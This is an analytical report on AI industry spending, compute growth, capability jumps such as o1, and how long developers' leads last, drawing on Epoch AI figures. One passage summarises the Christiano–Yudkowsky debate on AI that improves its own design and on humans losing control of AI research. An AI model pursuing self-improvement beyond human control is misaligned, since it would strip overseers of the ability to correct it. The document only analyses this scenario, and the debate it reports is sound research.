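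Only part of this money pays for training. About $28 billion of Amazon's quarterly total went to businesses other than its cloud division. Even OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of its research share went to experiments rather than final training runs.

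### Whether rivalry caused the growth

The sequence of moves suggests that rivalry drove spending, but companies might have spent as much without it. The best statistical evidence for rivalry comes from 2023. The AI computing capacity that companies added each quarter grew about sixfold that year, just after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. This is roughly the pattern to expect if ChatGPT set off a race among developers. However, ChatGPT also attracted an enormous number of customers, and Nvidia's much faster H100 went on sale in quantity at about the same time. Both would have increased capacity even if OpenAI had had no competitors.

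Training compute for individual models has not surged similarly. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. Epoch AI calculated how much compute later models would have used if the record had grown four- or fivefold each year from there.

| Model | At 4× a year | At 5× a year | Estimated actual FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Gemini Ultra, December 2023 | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

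OpenAI finished training GPT-4 three months before ChatGPT came out, so GPT-4 was not a response to ChatGPT's success. Gemini Ultra might have been, but its training compute fits Google's long-run growth of about fivefold a year. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is for xAI's Grok 4, which came out in July 2025 and used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The record therefore grew about 4.0-fold a year between GPT-4 and Grok 4, compared with 4.5-fold a year between GPT-3 and GPT-4. These rates give no sign that the commercial race made training compute grow faster, though they can't establish a slowdown, because each compares only two models and developers have disclosed little about recent training runs.

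The two sets of figures are compatible because most new chips did not go into record training runs. Developers used many of them to serve customers and run experiments, and companies outside the leading group bought a large share. OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and less a year earlier.

Even so, the steady growth in training compute doesn't rule out rivalry as a cause. A constant growth rate requires ever larger sums. At 3.5-fold a year, a $5 million training budget becomes $750 million in four years. A research department might find the first amount, but the second needs outside investors or a rich parent company, and these may have paid because they feared a rival. Rivalry could have kept the growth going without speeding it up. Rivalry also began before ChatGPT, as Scott's email shows, so it was already present in the years after 2020.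 Nor could Epoch AI rule out an acceleration. It estimated growth of 4.4-fold a year from February 2022 to May 2024, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.5 to 11.8.

### Scaling laws, customers and fear

Scaling laws gave developers a reason to spend more on training even without rivals. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. A developer that trusts such a formula can estimate how much a larger model will improve before paying to train it. Epoch AI attributes about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the decade to 2024 to greater scale, so spending on scale had a good record. This explanation fits the steady growth in spending well, including the growth before there was much of a market. But a scaling law predicts only the reduction in error. Whether that improvement is worth a billion dollars, and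 worth having this year rather than in three years, depends on customers and competitors.

Customer demand can explain much of the spending since 2024. You and Bye (2026) report in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $2.1 billion at the start of 2024 to $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion that August. They describe a loop in which better models bring in revenue, revenue pays for computing power, and computing power makes better models. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in October 2026 that demand still exceeded supply. Epoch AI estimated in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that demand for model output was growing about tenfold a year, while the amount the world's chips could supply was growing three- to fourfold.

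Revenue explains the earlier years less well. OpenAI reportedly took in $28 million in 2022, the year it finished training GPT-4. Anthropic's optimistic projection for 2025 was a loss of $5.2 billion on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to reporting that Epoch AI cites. Investors were paying for revenue they expected later. That is normal in a growing industry and doesn't by itself show fear of rivals, although expected revenue depends partly on staying ahead of them.

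Fear of falling behind is the explanation best supported by what people said. Besides Scott's email, the evidence includes a petition that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed by the summer of 2026. The signatories cited "intense competitive pressure" and acknowledged that no developer could risk slowing alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. They see the companies from the inside, but most employees don't set budgets. Companies also have an obvious interest in blaming their rivals for a pace that also suits their own plans.

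These explanations differ most in what they imply a developer would do if its rivals dropped out. A developer guided by scaling laws would keep spending until larger models no longer improved enough to be worth the money. One guided by customer demand would spend what sales justified, which might be less than now because its customers would have nowhere else to go. One driven by fear of its rivals would cut back sharply. A leading developer's rivals have never all dropped out at once, so the available evidence comes from smaller changes in competition.

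Timing can help show whether fear of rivals drove spending. If a company raised its budget straight after a rival's advance, with no change in its own sales or in the evidence about scaling, fear of that rival would be the most likely reason. Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI comes closest to this case. It was made in 2019, when OpenAI had almost no revenue and had not yet published its well-known scaling laws for language models, which appeared in January 2020. But this was a single decision, and the amount was a small fraction of later spending.

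Alphabet could not meet all the demand for its cloud in 2026, yet it allocated its own chips first to developing its most advanced models, according to a summary of its July earnings call in *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript on the Taiwanese investment site StatementDog. A company that cared only about current sales would have rented those chips out. xAI made nearly the opposite choice and rented all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, for up to $15 billion a year. A company mainly afraid of falling behind would probably not do that unless it could not use the chips well itself or needed the money to build more.

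Better evidence would come from internal budget papers showing what each developer expected its rivals to do and how much it would have spent if they had slowed. Without them, the most plausible reading is that spending rose for several reasons, whose importance changed over time. Evidence from scaling probably led developers to train larger models, fear of Google helped bring in the first large investor, and by 2025 customer demand gave developers a strong reason to expand whatever their rivals did. Rivalry probably added to total spending, but nobody has measured how much.

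In Gan's model, developers slow dramatically once arriving early no longer improves their odds of winning the prize. If evidence that scaling improves models and demand from customers explain a large part of actual spending, ending the contest would slow developers less than the model suggests, and a rule meant to slow them would have to restrict spending they would want even without rivals.

### Limits on further growth

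Developers can't keep lengthening their training runs. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier allows more training but commits it to older chips and methods. If chips and methods improve at a continuous rate g, the value of a run lasting T years is proportional to

T × e^(−gT),

which is greatest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, or 4.05-fold together. Then g = ln 4.05 = 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, about 8.6 months. Uncertainty about the inputs widens that to a range of 6 to 14 months.

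Training time has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and would reach this limit around May 2027, though the date could fall between 2025 and 2029. If everything else continued as before, growth in training compute would then drop from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but they would need to obtain chips faster than they do now.

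As the leading AI developers use more of the world's computing power, it will get harder for them to keep growing faster than the total supply. By Epoch AI's central estimates, OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s in December 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI division 1.0 million and xAI 0.6 million. Their combined 6.1 million was probably somewhat less than half of the world total, which was perhaps 12 to 16 million in operation. OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world total roughly tripled in 2025, so OpenAI had to take a larger share of the total to grow that fast.

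Epoch AI illustrates how soon developers would have to stop expanding their computing power faster than the world total grows. If two developers hold 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their own each year while the world total triples, they will have 40% after two and a half years and more than 80% after five. Beyond that, they can grow only as fast as the total. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require the world to more than double its capital spending on AI every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Even if spending stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for years and each new generation of chips would be better, so progress would slow rather than stop.

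Sources disagree about whether money will run short before chips do. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at about $38 billion, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has put it as high as $50 billion. The Information, introducing a panel of executives from companies that rent out AI chips, calls capital the main bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, citing Anthropic's experience. In November 2025, with less than $9 billion in yearly revenue, Anthropic announced a $50 billion construction programme, and lenders have since provided or committed nearly that much.

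The largest of these loans, $34.5 billion, pays for Google-designed chips that a separate company buys and leases to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees $30 billion of it. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom did not guarantee, which also ranks behind the rest for repayment. So lenders will finance a leading developer's growth, but a supplier that profits from the sale guaranteed most of this loan. Smaller companies without such a backer may well struggle to raise money.

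### Commitments that make slowing expensive

Payments a developer still owes can affect whether it slows down, while money already spent on chips in principle should not, because it is gone either way. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's filing for the third quarter of 2026 lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some stretching past 2031. Most of that is for future purchases, and $152 billion is for leases that have not yet begun and other obligations. Anthropic, which is smaller and less diversified, has a similar problem. Its prospectus shows that it owes billions for computing power while its customers can leave at any time, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026).

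The cost of slowing down depends on what a developer gives up. A developer that stops training larger models but keeps selling its existing ones can use the freed chips to serve customers, and those chips will earn money as long as demand exceeds supply. But customers may move to a rival's newer model while the developer's lease payments continue. A rule that applied to all developers would remove most of that risk for established products, but it would not protect a developer that had borrowed against sales of models it had not yet built.

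Investors outside the industry would also lose money in a slowdown. Axios reports that roughly 40% of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Fitzgerald expects the four largest spenders to invest about $1 trillion in 2027 unless the industry slows substantially. Each additional year of contracts on that scale would raise the cost of a later slowdown for the companies and for any government that imposed it.

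## What counts as a jump in capability

A jump is an advance well above what the earlier trend implied for its date. Its size is the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to reach the new level, minus the years that actually passed. This measure comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a search through the history of technology for sudden advances. In its worked example, a record had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600. Five years later, a new invention reached 800. That was 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, so the invention was 95 years ahead of the trend.

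AI Impacts, a small research group, called an advance large if it was at least 100 years ahead of the earlier trend, and robust if that trend was clear enough that the advance plainly fell outside it. The group examined 38 trends, picked because they looked likely to contain jumps, and found at least one large and robust jump in 12 of them. The first nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that started the boom in neural networks, was less than ten years ahead of its trend, although there were only two years of earlier results to compare it with.

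Ten years is too coarse a threshold for the scaling era, which has lasted only about seven years. At the rate the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose between GPT-4 and early 2025, ten years of progress would be about 64 points, nearly twice the gap between GPT-4 and Claude Fable 5. The jumps discussed below are therefore measured in months of progress. Even a 12-month jump could upset a rival's or regulator's plans.

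The size of a jump also depends on which curve describes the earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of the SS Great Eastern, a Victorian steamship about five times as heavy as any before it. Measured against an exponential trend, the ship was about 400 years ahead. But British warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a hyperbola, and measured against that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

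### Gaps, new trends and publicity

A long gap between releases can make ordinary progress look sudden. If capability rises steadily, a developer that waits two and a half years between models will seem to leap forward with each release, and one that releases a model every three months will seem to improve slowly, though neither has made a jump.

A change of trend is also different from a jump, although the two can occur together. In 1986 physicists found the first of a new family of superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when they are cold enough. It worked at a temperature not far above the previous record. But the record had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, and it then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, with a large jump in 1987. Grace treats this as a case where a new technology mainly changed the rate of progress. After such a change, a forecast based on the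 old trend is wrong by more each year, whereas after a one-off jump its error stays constant.

Public attention can change suddenly when capability has not. ChatGPT made AI famous in November 2022, but Epoch AI dates GPT-3.5, the model family behind it, to March of that year. ChatGPT was new because it let anyone talk to the model for free. Attention has kept changing since then. Predictions of very powerful AI became bolder after OpenAI's first reasoning models and more cautious later in 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, while the models became a little more useful every month.

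### From GPT-2 to GPT-5

The table compares successive GPT models by training compute and time horizon, using Epoch AI's figures. The last column shows how long each increase in time horizon would take if the horizon doubled every 6.5 months, which is roughly METR's long-run trend.

| Step | Time between releases | Training compute | Time horizon | Time needed on trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 to GPT-3 | 7 months | × 160 | × 4 | 12 months |
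| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 34 months | × 70 | × 36 | 34 months |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 29 months | × 3 | × 25 | 30 months |

GPT-3 seems to be five months ahead if we date GPT-2 to November 2019, when OpenAI released the largest version, which it had held back since announcing the model in February. Counting from the announcement, GPT-3 took 15 months and was slightly late. The measurements are also poor at this level. GPT-3's time horizon was about 9 seconds, and GPT-2's was somewhere between almost nothing and 8 seconds.

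The 160-fold increase in training compute was a clearer break, equal to just over three years of growth at the fivefold yearly rate seen since 2020. But Microsoft had announced a model with 17 billion parameters in February 2020, so GPT-3, with 175 billion, was about ten times larger than its nearest predecessor, not a hundred. An informal extrapolation of results on Penn Treebank, an old test of word prediction, put GPT-3 one or two years ahead of the trend. That is a jump by the definition used here, though a small one by AI Impacts' standards.

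GPT-4 was almost exactly on the time-horizon trend. On the ECI, it was about 3 points above the line that later record-setting models followed, or half a year ahead, but the uncertainty in its score is larger than that gap. It probably seemed like a leap in large part because it came almost three years after GPT-3.

GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, and Epoch AI judges both this step and the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 consistent with the long-run trend. Even so, GPT-5 looked much less dramatic when it came out, because OpenAI had released several models since GPT-4. It beat the two-month-old o3-pro by only 2.5 points on the ECI. Few ordinary benchmarks stayed useful long enough to compare GPT-3 with GPT-5.

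The compute column shows a bigger change. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used only about three times as much training compute as GPT-4, although the true figure could be anywhere from one to ten times. Gains that once required a far larger training run now came largely from other methods, including reasoning.

### The first reasoning models

The best candidate for a jump since GPT-3 is o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI released in full in December 2024. Epoch AI fitted a line to the non-reasoning models that set records between GPT-4 and early 2025. The line rises by about 6 points a year and predicts a score of 134.3 for a model released when o1 was, but o1 scored 142.7. The difference of 8.4 points is about 16 months of progress at the earlier rate, and it is too large to be explained by scatter around the line. The top of Epoch AI's 90% range for the next non-reasoning record was 139.2,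 which is below the bottom of the range for o1's score.

The advance came in two steps. o1-mini, released in September 2024, was about eight months ahead of the trend line but still within the range for an ordinary model. Six weeks later, Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet came within 2.4 points of o1-mini's score, though it was not a reasoning model.

Time horizons show almost no jump. o1's was 39 minutes, compared with 30 for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released two months earlier, which puts o1 less than a month ahead of the trend. Both figures have wide error ranges, so the actual jump could have been moderate. But METR's tasks are mostly long pieces of software work, while the ECI includes many mathematics and science questions, which benefited most from long written reasoning. o1 may therefore have jumped a year or more on hard exam questions but hardly at all on programming.

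### Orion and the reported stall

Within one week in November 2024, between the releases of o1-mini and o1, several news organisations reported that AI progress was slowing. They focused on Orion, OpenAI's code name for its next large model. Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?* (2024) collects the reports. The Information wrote that Orion was better than OpenAI's earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Reuters described delays and disappointing results at several leading developers. Bloomberg also reported that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations and that Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left that May, told Reuters that the age of scaling had given way to a new age of discovery.

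OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. It disappointed people who expected another step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. It scored 137.6 on the ECI, 5 points below o1, which had been released ten weeks earlier. But it was about 2 points above the previous two years' trend for non-reasoning models, or about four months ahead.

The reports were right that larger models alone were no longer enough to impress, but they predicted poorly what came next. The highest ECI score rose from 136.6 at the time of the reports to 150 with GPT-5 nine months later, a larger gain than in the 20 months before the reports. Understanding AI predicted that scaling would keep disappointing developers, but it also guessed that further progress might need models that could reason better, and that guess proved right almost immediately.

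### Whether the trend itself became steeper

Epoch AI finds that the record score on the ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since o1-mini, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. This faster growth matters more than o1's initial jump, because each year at the new rate widens the gap over the old trend by 8 points, about as much as the whole jump. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was nearly three years ahead of the projected trend for non-reasoning models.

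The strongest releases of 2026 look ordinary against the new line. GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, was about six weeks ahead of it, and Claude Fable 5 was about two weeks ahead. No model beat Fable 5 for the next two months, and by mid-August the record score was seven weeks behind the line. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, which the line reaches in late September. Time horizons can't serve as a second check on these models because METR has too few tasks long enough to measure them.

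An earlier Epoch AI analysis fitted two straight lines to the records from December 2021 to December 2025, the first rising by 8 points a year and the second by 15. It put the change of pace in April 2024, five months before o1-mini, with a 90% range from March 2023 to August 2024. That whole range is before the first reasoning model, but this is only weak evidence that something else caused the change, because the method forced the two lines to meet. If scores actually jumped and then rose faster, the steeper line would have to start too early to reach the higher scores.

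Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures of capability. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, tested its predictions against the next six months of scores, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the test. On the ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks, the best predictions overall came from separate lines for non-reasoning and reasoning models, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times steeper after it. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the analysis is good evidence that progress sped up but doesn't establish the exact shape of the trend.

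The fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a modest change. The other three measures draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers by computer and automatically reward models for correct ones, so progress may have sped up less in other areas.

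More fundamentally, all these slopes depend on the ECI's assumption that every benchmark has an S-curve of the same basic shape. If the shape could vary from one benchmark to another, the data would still determine roughly which models are better, but not by how much. One could then stretch or compress the upper part of the scale to make the same history look like acceleration or steady progress. People also write new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so a change in how benchmarks are written could be mistaken for a change in AI progress.

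This objection weakens any claim that progress doubled or that o1 was exactly 16 months ahead, but it doesn't change the order of the models. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4.1, which came out two and four months after o1 and don't write out long reasoning, both scored lower. Reasoning therefore put o1 ahead of OpenAI's newer non-reasoning models, whatever the size of the lead.

### Why a crowded field might have fewer jumps

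In 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of AI, debated whether AI would advance smoothly or in jumps (transcript in Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano argued that a technology is easier to improve when people have spent little on it. Once it becomes valuable, many companies invest in every promising part of it and find the easy improvements, leaving a large number of small ones. If a very powerful system is worth building for some sum, a slightly weaker one was probably worth building six months earlier for half as much, so somebody will have built it. On this view, competition makes progress both faster and smoother.

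His example of a neglected field was the game of Go. Individual programmers had written the best Go programs until DeepMind assigned a large team to the problem and produced AlphaGo and then AlphaZero. He estimated the size of the jump in a later exchange, "Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky". Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, which is 16 years of progress at that rate, made in five years. After allowing for better hardware and a test that favored AlphaZero, he estimated a jump of about ten years. Chess had received much more attention from programmers, and AI Impacts found no ten-year jump in chess between 1984 and 2018.

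Yudkowsky doubted that investors spread their money so evenly. Plenty of people were spending money on transport when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, but hardly anyone was spending it on that design. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of a secret, something knowable that few people yet know. A trillion dollars could go into AI while the method that mattered most received almost none of it, and then one company could spend a billion dollars on that method before anyone else had spent a hundred million. Nuclear weapons fit this description fairly well. Grace notes that by the time scientists understood they were possible, building them was already worth a huge effort. Such a jump can be larger in a well-funded field, because money is available to develop the idea as soon as someone finds it.

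He also argued that small improvements in a technology can have large effects. In a nuclear pile, each generation of splitting atoms triggers the next. If 1,000 splits cause 999 more, the reaction dies out, but if they cause 1,001, it keeps growing. An AI that improves its own design might cross a similar threshold. Christiano replied that AI would first help people do research somewhat faster, and that when its contribution overtook theirs, research would continue at about the pace they had already reached.

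Yudkowsky also complained that progress often looks gradual only in hindsight, once someone has found the right measure to plot, as Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains. That applies to the comparisons above, since time horizons and the ECI both date from 2025 and nobody could have used them to forecast GPT-4. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was claiming credit for surprises he hadn't predicted, and pressed him to name some in advance.

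### GPT-3 and o1 as tests

GPT-3 fits Christiano's account of neglected methods. Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalls that around 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger, because the field seemed to lack better ideas. The GPT-3 paper convinced him that a larger model would simply be better at many tasks. Before 2020, even some experts undervalued scale, and OpenAI could gain a lot by taking it seriously. Christiano explained the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 by noting that OpenAI had spent about 100 times as much.

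A hundredfold increase is possible only while budgets are small, since it would turn a $1 billion training run into a $100 billion one. Once rivals saw what scale could do, they increased their own spending, and no later model has departed from the training-compute trend as GPT-3 did. Christiano said, however, that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if spending rose tenfold in a single year at the level of hundreds of billions of dollars.

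Reasoning models are harder for his view to explain. By 2024, money had poured into AI as he expected. He had put yearly spending on AI research at around $10 billion in 2021, and the largest technology companies were soon spending many times that on data centres. If a crowded field leaves few large gains unclaimed, a gain of 16 months on the ECI should not have been available. Yet reasoning models achieved one through a different way of training and running models, which didn't require a record training run. This looks like one of Yudkowsky's secrets, at least on a small scale.

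The rest of the episode went more as Christiano expected. The method was fairly weak at first and then improved. DeepSeek and Anthropic released strong reasoning models within about ten weeks of o1, so the gain did not stay with one company. The jump amounted to a little over a year of progress on the most favourable measure, compared with ten years for AlphaZero. Developers had neglected the method despite competing with each other, but competition may have ensured that somebody found it before the accumulated gain became very large.

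Since then progress has been faster and fairly smooth. All 13 reasoning models that set ECI records up to June 2026 were within about eight weeks of the fitted line. This is limited evidence of smoothness, because Epoch AI drew the line through those same models, and an average over dozens of benchmarks can hide a jump in any one skill. Even with fewer competitors, steady growth in computing power could have produced a smooth record. The history is consistent with Christiano's claim that competition smooths progress, but there is no less competitive AI industry to compare it with.

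It also doesn't test Yudkowsky's main worry, since he allowed that measurements might stay on trend until an AI could improve itself without human help. For that stage, Christiano expected AI to double the speed of the whole field's research first, then perhaps to double it again after six months and again after another three. If he is right, the trend should bend upwards for a year or more before humans lose control of AI research. Developers and governments would have that time to react, but they may get no such warning if Yudkowsky is right.

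## How long a developer's lead lasts

A developer's lead is the time a rival would need to reach the developer's present capability. A developer that sees a warning sign and wants to stay ahead can pause to deal with it only for that long. The same gap in benchmark scores gives a shorter lead when progress is faster. A 3-point gap on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes half a year to close at 6 points a year, the rate before reasoning models, and 11 weeks at the later rate of 14 points a year.

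### Four kinds of lead

A company can lead in released models, unreleased models, computing power or customers, and it is often ahead in one and behind in another. OpenAI and Anthropic were in that position in 2026:

| Kind of lead | OpenAI | Anthropic | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best released model, April 22, 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, ECI 158.6 | Claude Opus 4.7, ECI 155.9 | OpenAI |
| Known unreleased model, same date | GPT-5.5 Pro, out the next day, ECI 161.7 | Claude Mythos Preview, 159.2 on Anthropic's own index | Unclear |
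| Computing power, December 2025 | 1.74 million H100 equivalents | 1.19 million | OpenAI |
| Annualized revenue, August 2026 | About $40 billion | More than $65 billion | Anthropic |

The Mythos score comes from The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Anthropic calculates its own version of the ECI, which may not be on quite the same scale as Epoch AI's. Anthropic or OpenAI may also have had a stronger model that nobody outside the company knew about. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) gives Anthropic's revenue. OpenAI's revenue is calculated by subtracting Anthropic's from the $105 billion that You and Bye reported for the two companies together.

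A lead in customers can outlast the lead in capability that produced it. At the end of 2023, ChatGPT took 39% of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft's products, which ran on OpenAI's models, took another 30%. Google had 7%. Korinek and Vipra found that by November 2024 the top models were so close that users would prefer an answer from OpenAI's best model to one from Google's only 55% of the time. OpenAI still had far more users and revenue.

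### Time in first place

In July 2026 Epoch AI measured how long each model had stayed first on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at 98 days. The 17 models that led from Claude 3 Opus up to June 2026 stayed first for a median of about seven weeks.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead "changed hands 17 times". That is true of models but not of companies, because OpenAI often replaced its own model. In Epoch AI's scores from September 2026, the 17 changes of model include only nine changes of company:

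| Company in first place | From | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 194 |
| Google DeepMind | March 2025 | 22 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 216 |
| Google DeepMind | November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Still first in mid-August |

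OpenAI was first for 80% of the time between GPT-4's loss of the lead and June 2026. Only three companies have ever been first.

The seven-week figure is also shorter than a developer's typical lead, because a model's time in first place ends even when its own developer releases the better model. GPT-5 was first for 61 days before GPT-5 Pro replaced it, but rivals took 103 days to match GPT-5's score. For the 16 record-setting models from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro, the median time until another company matched or beat the model's score was 90 days, or 13 weeks. If scores within half a point count as equal, the median falls to nine weeks. OpenAI's o3, for example, led for 216 days by the strict count, but only 84 if xAI's Grok 4, which scored 0.15 points less, counts as a match.

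The scores also change as Epoch AI adds data and refits the index. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had beaten GPT-5.5 Pro by one point. In the July data it was 0.3 points behind, and by September it was 0.8 points ahead. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 when Lee compared it with GPT-6 Astra, but 166 in Epoch AI's newsletter of October 23. Two points equal about seven weeks of progress, which is also the median stay at the top. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) revises the method to estimate uncertainty better and compare pairs of models directly, which should help separate real changes of leader from noise.

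GPT-4's year-long lead is therefore still unusual after these corrections, but part of the difference from later models comes from faster progress rather than closer rivals. A large gain also no longer guarantees a long lead. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch AI, eight points above Fable 5.1's October score. About a week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked second on its separate index.

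### How many developers follow

Korinek and Vipra counted how many developers had passed the original GPT-4. In September 2023 they had described a market in which GPT-4 was well ahead of everything else. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat it on LMSYS, a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The votes produce Elo ratings, and the chance that model A beats model B is

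P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400)),

where Δ is A's rating minus B's. The top model then had 1,340 points and the original GPT-4 had 1,186, so the newer model would win about 71% of the time.

The ECI gives a much lower count. In the September 2026 data, only six developers, including OpenAI, had by that date released a model that scored above the original GPT-4. Part of the difference is that the index has no score for some of the other developers' models. People who vote on chat answers may also reward a pleasant style that benchmarks don't measure.

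Even by the lower count, a capability soon spreads beyond the first rival to reach it. When the first rival will catch up matters most to a leader deciding whether it can wait, but a government trying to keep a dangerous capability from spreading has to consider every developer that will reach it within a year or two.

### How rivals catch up

Published papers were once the easiest way to learn a leading developer's methods. Google published the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. OpenAI published its own scaling laws in 2020. This source of information has shrunk the most. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method. Epoch AI has a confident estimate of GPT-3's training compute but no estimate for the four models that set records on the Epoch Capabilities Index between February and June 2026. Developers of open-weight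 models still publish much more, so companies that are behind can often learn more from each other than from the leader.

When staff change employers, as Anthropic's founders did, they take their knowledge of which methods worked and which failed. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI as part of a $650 million licensing deal. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, as did Google DeepMind with Character.ai. Keeping methods secret doesn't stop knowledge from spreading this way, and it makes experienced hires more valuable.

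Most developers also buy from the same chip supplier, Nvidia, which sold to all the leading developers and held an estimated 98% of the market for data-centre graphics chips in early 2024. A rival with enough money could therefore buy much the same equipment as the leader, as xAI did on its way into the top three, and publishing less would not prevent this. Google's own chips are only a partial exception, because Anthropic can use them too.

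Rivals can also learn simply that something is possible. Before September 2024, a company that put a large team on reasoning models risked finding that they didn't work. OpenAI's first o1 models removed most of that doubt, even though OpenAI kept the training method secret and hid the models' full reasoning from users. DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-mini's score 130 days after o1-mini came out. A developer gives this information away when it releases or announces a model, which is one reason its lead might last longer in models it hasn't released or announced.

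Finally, followers can use more efficient methods. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months after GPT-4, scored 7 points higher on the ECI with less than a sixth of the training compute. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, which implies that matching GPT-4 would have taken about a seventh of its training compute by then. Epoch AI also finds that the price of using a model of a given standard is falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology. Secrecy slows the spread of more efficient methods, but developers can rediscover them or, through distillation, train on a stronger model's outputs.

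There is no clear sign that leads have grown since 2024. The median time to match a record was 78 days for the six records set in 2024 and 100 days for the ten set from 2025 to April 2026. Counting near matches, it was nine weeks in both periods. Leads should have grown if publishing less had greatly slowed rivals down, but perhaps rivals could still catch up by the other routes. OpenAI had already stopped publishing its main methods by 2024, so it isn't possible to tell from these figures how long the same leads would have lasted in a more open industry.

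### What a lead buys

A lead gives a developer time to be cautious before a rival overtakes it. Suppose a leader needs 12 weeks to find out whether it can safely build on its newest model. It stops making its models more capable during that time, while its closest rival carries on as before. If the leader starts a year ahead, it is still 40 weeks ahead at the end. If it starts seven weeks ahead, the rival passes it after seven weeks and ends up five weeks ahead, or about 1.3 ECI points at the recent rate of progress.

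The leader could also slow down without stopping. If it cuts its speed by a fraction f, a lead of L weeks lasts L/f weeks. At half speed, a seven-week lead lasts 14 weeks, which is long enough for the safety work if the developer can do that work while development continues.

| Leader's choice | Starting 7 weeks ahead | Starting 52 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Half speed for 12 weeks | 1 week ahead | 46 weeks ahead |
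| Full stop for 12 weeks | 5 weeks behind | 40 weeks ahead |
| Full stop for 12 weeks on each of three models | 29 weeks behind | 16 weeks ahead |

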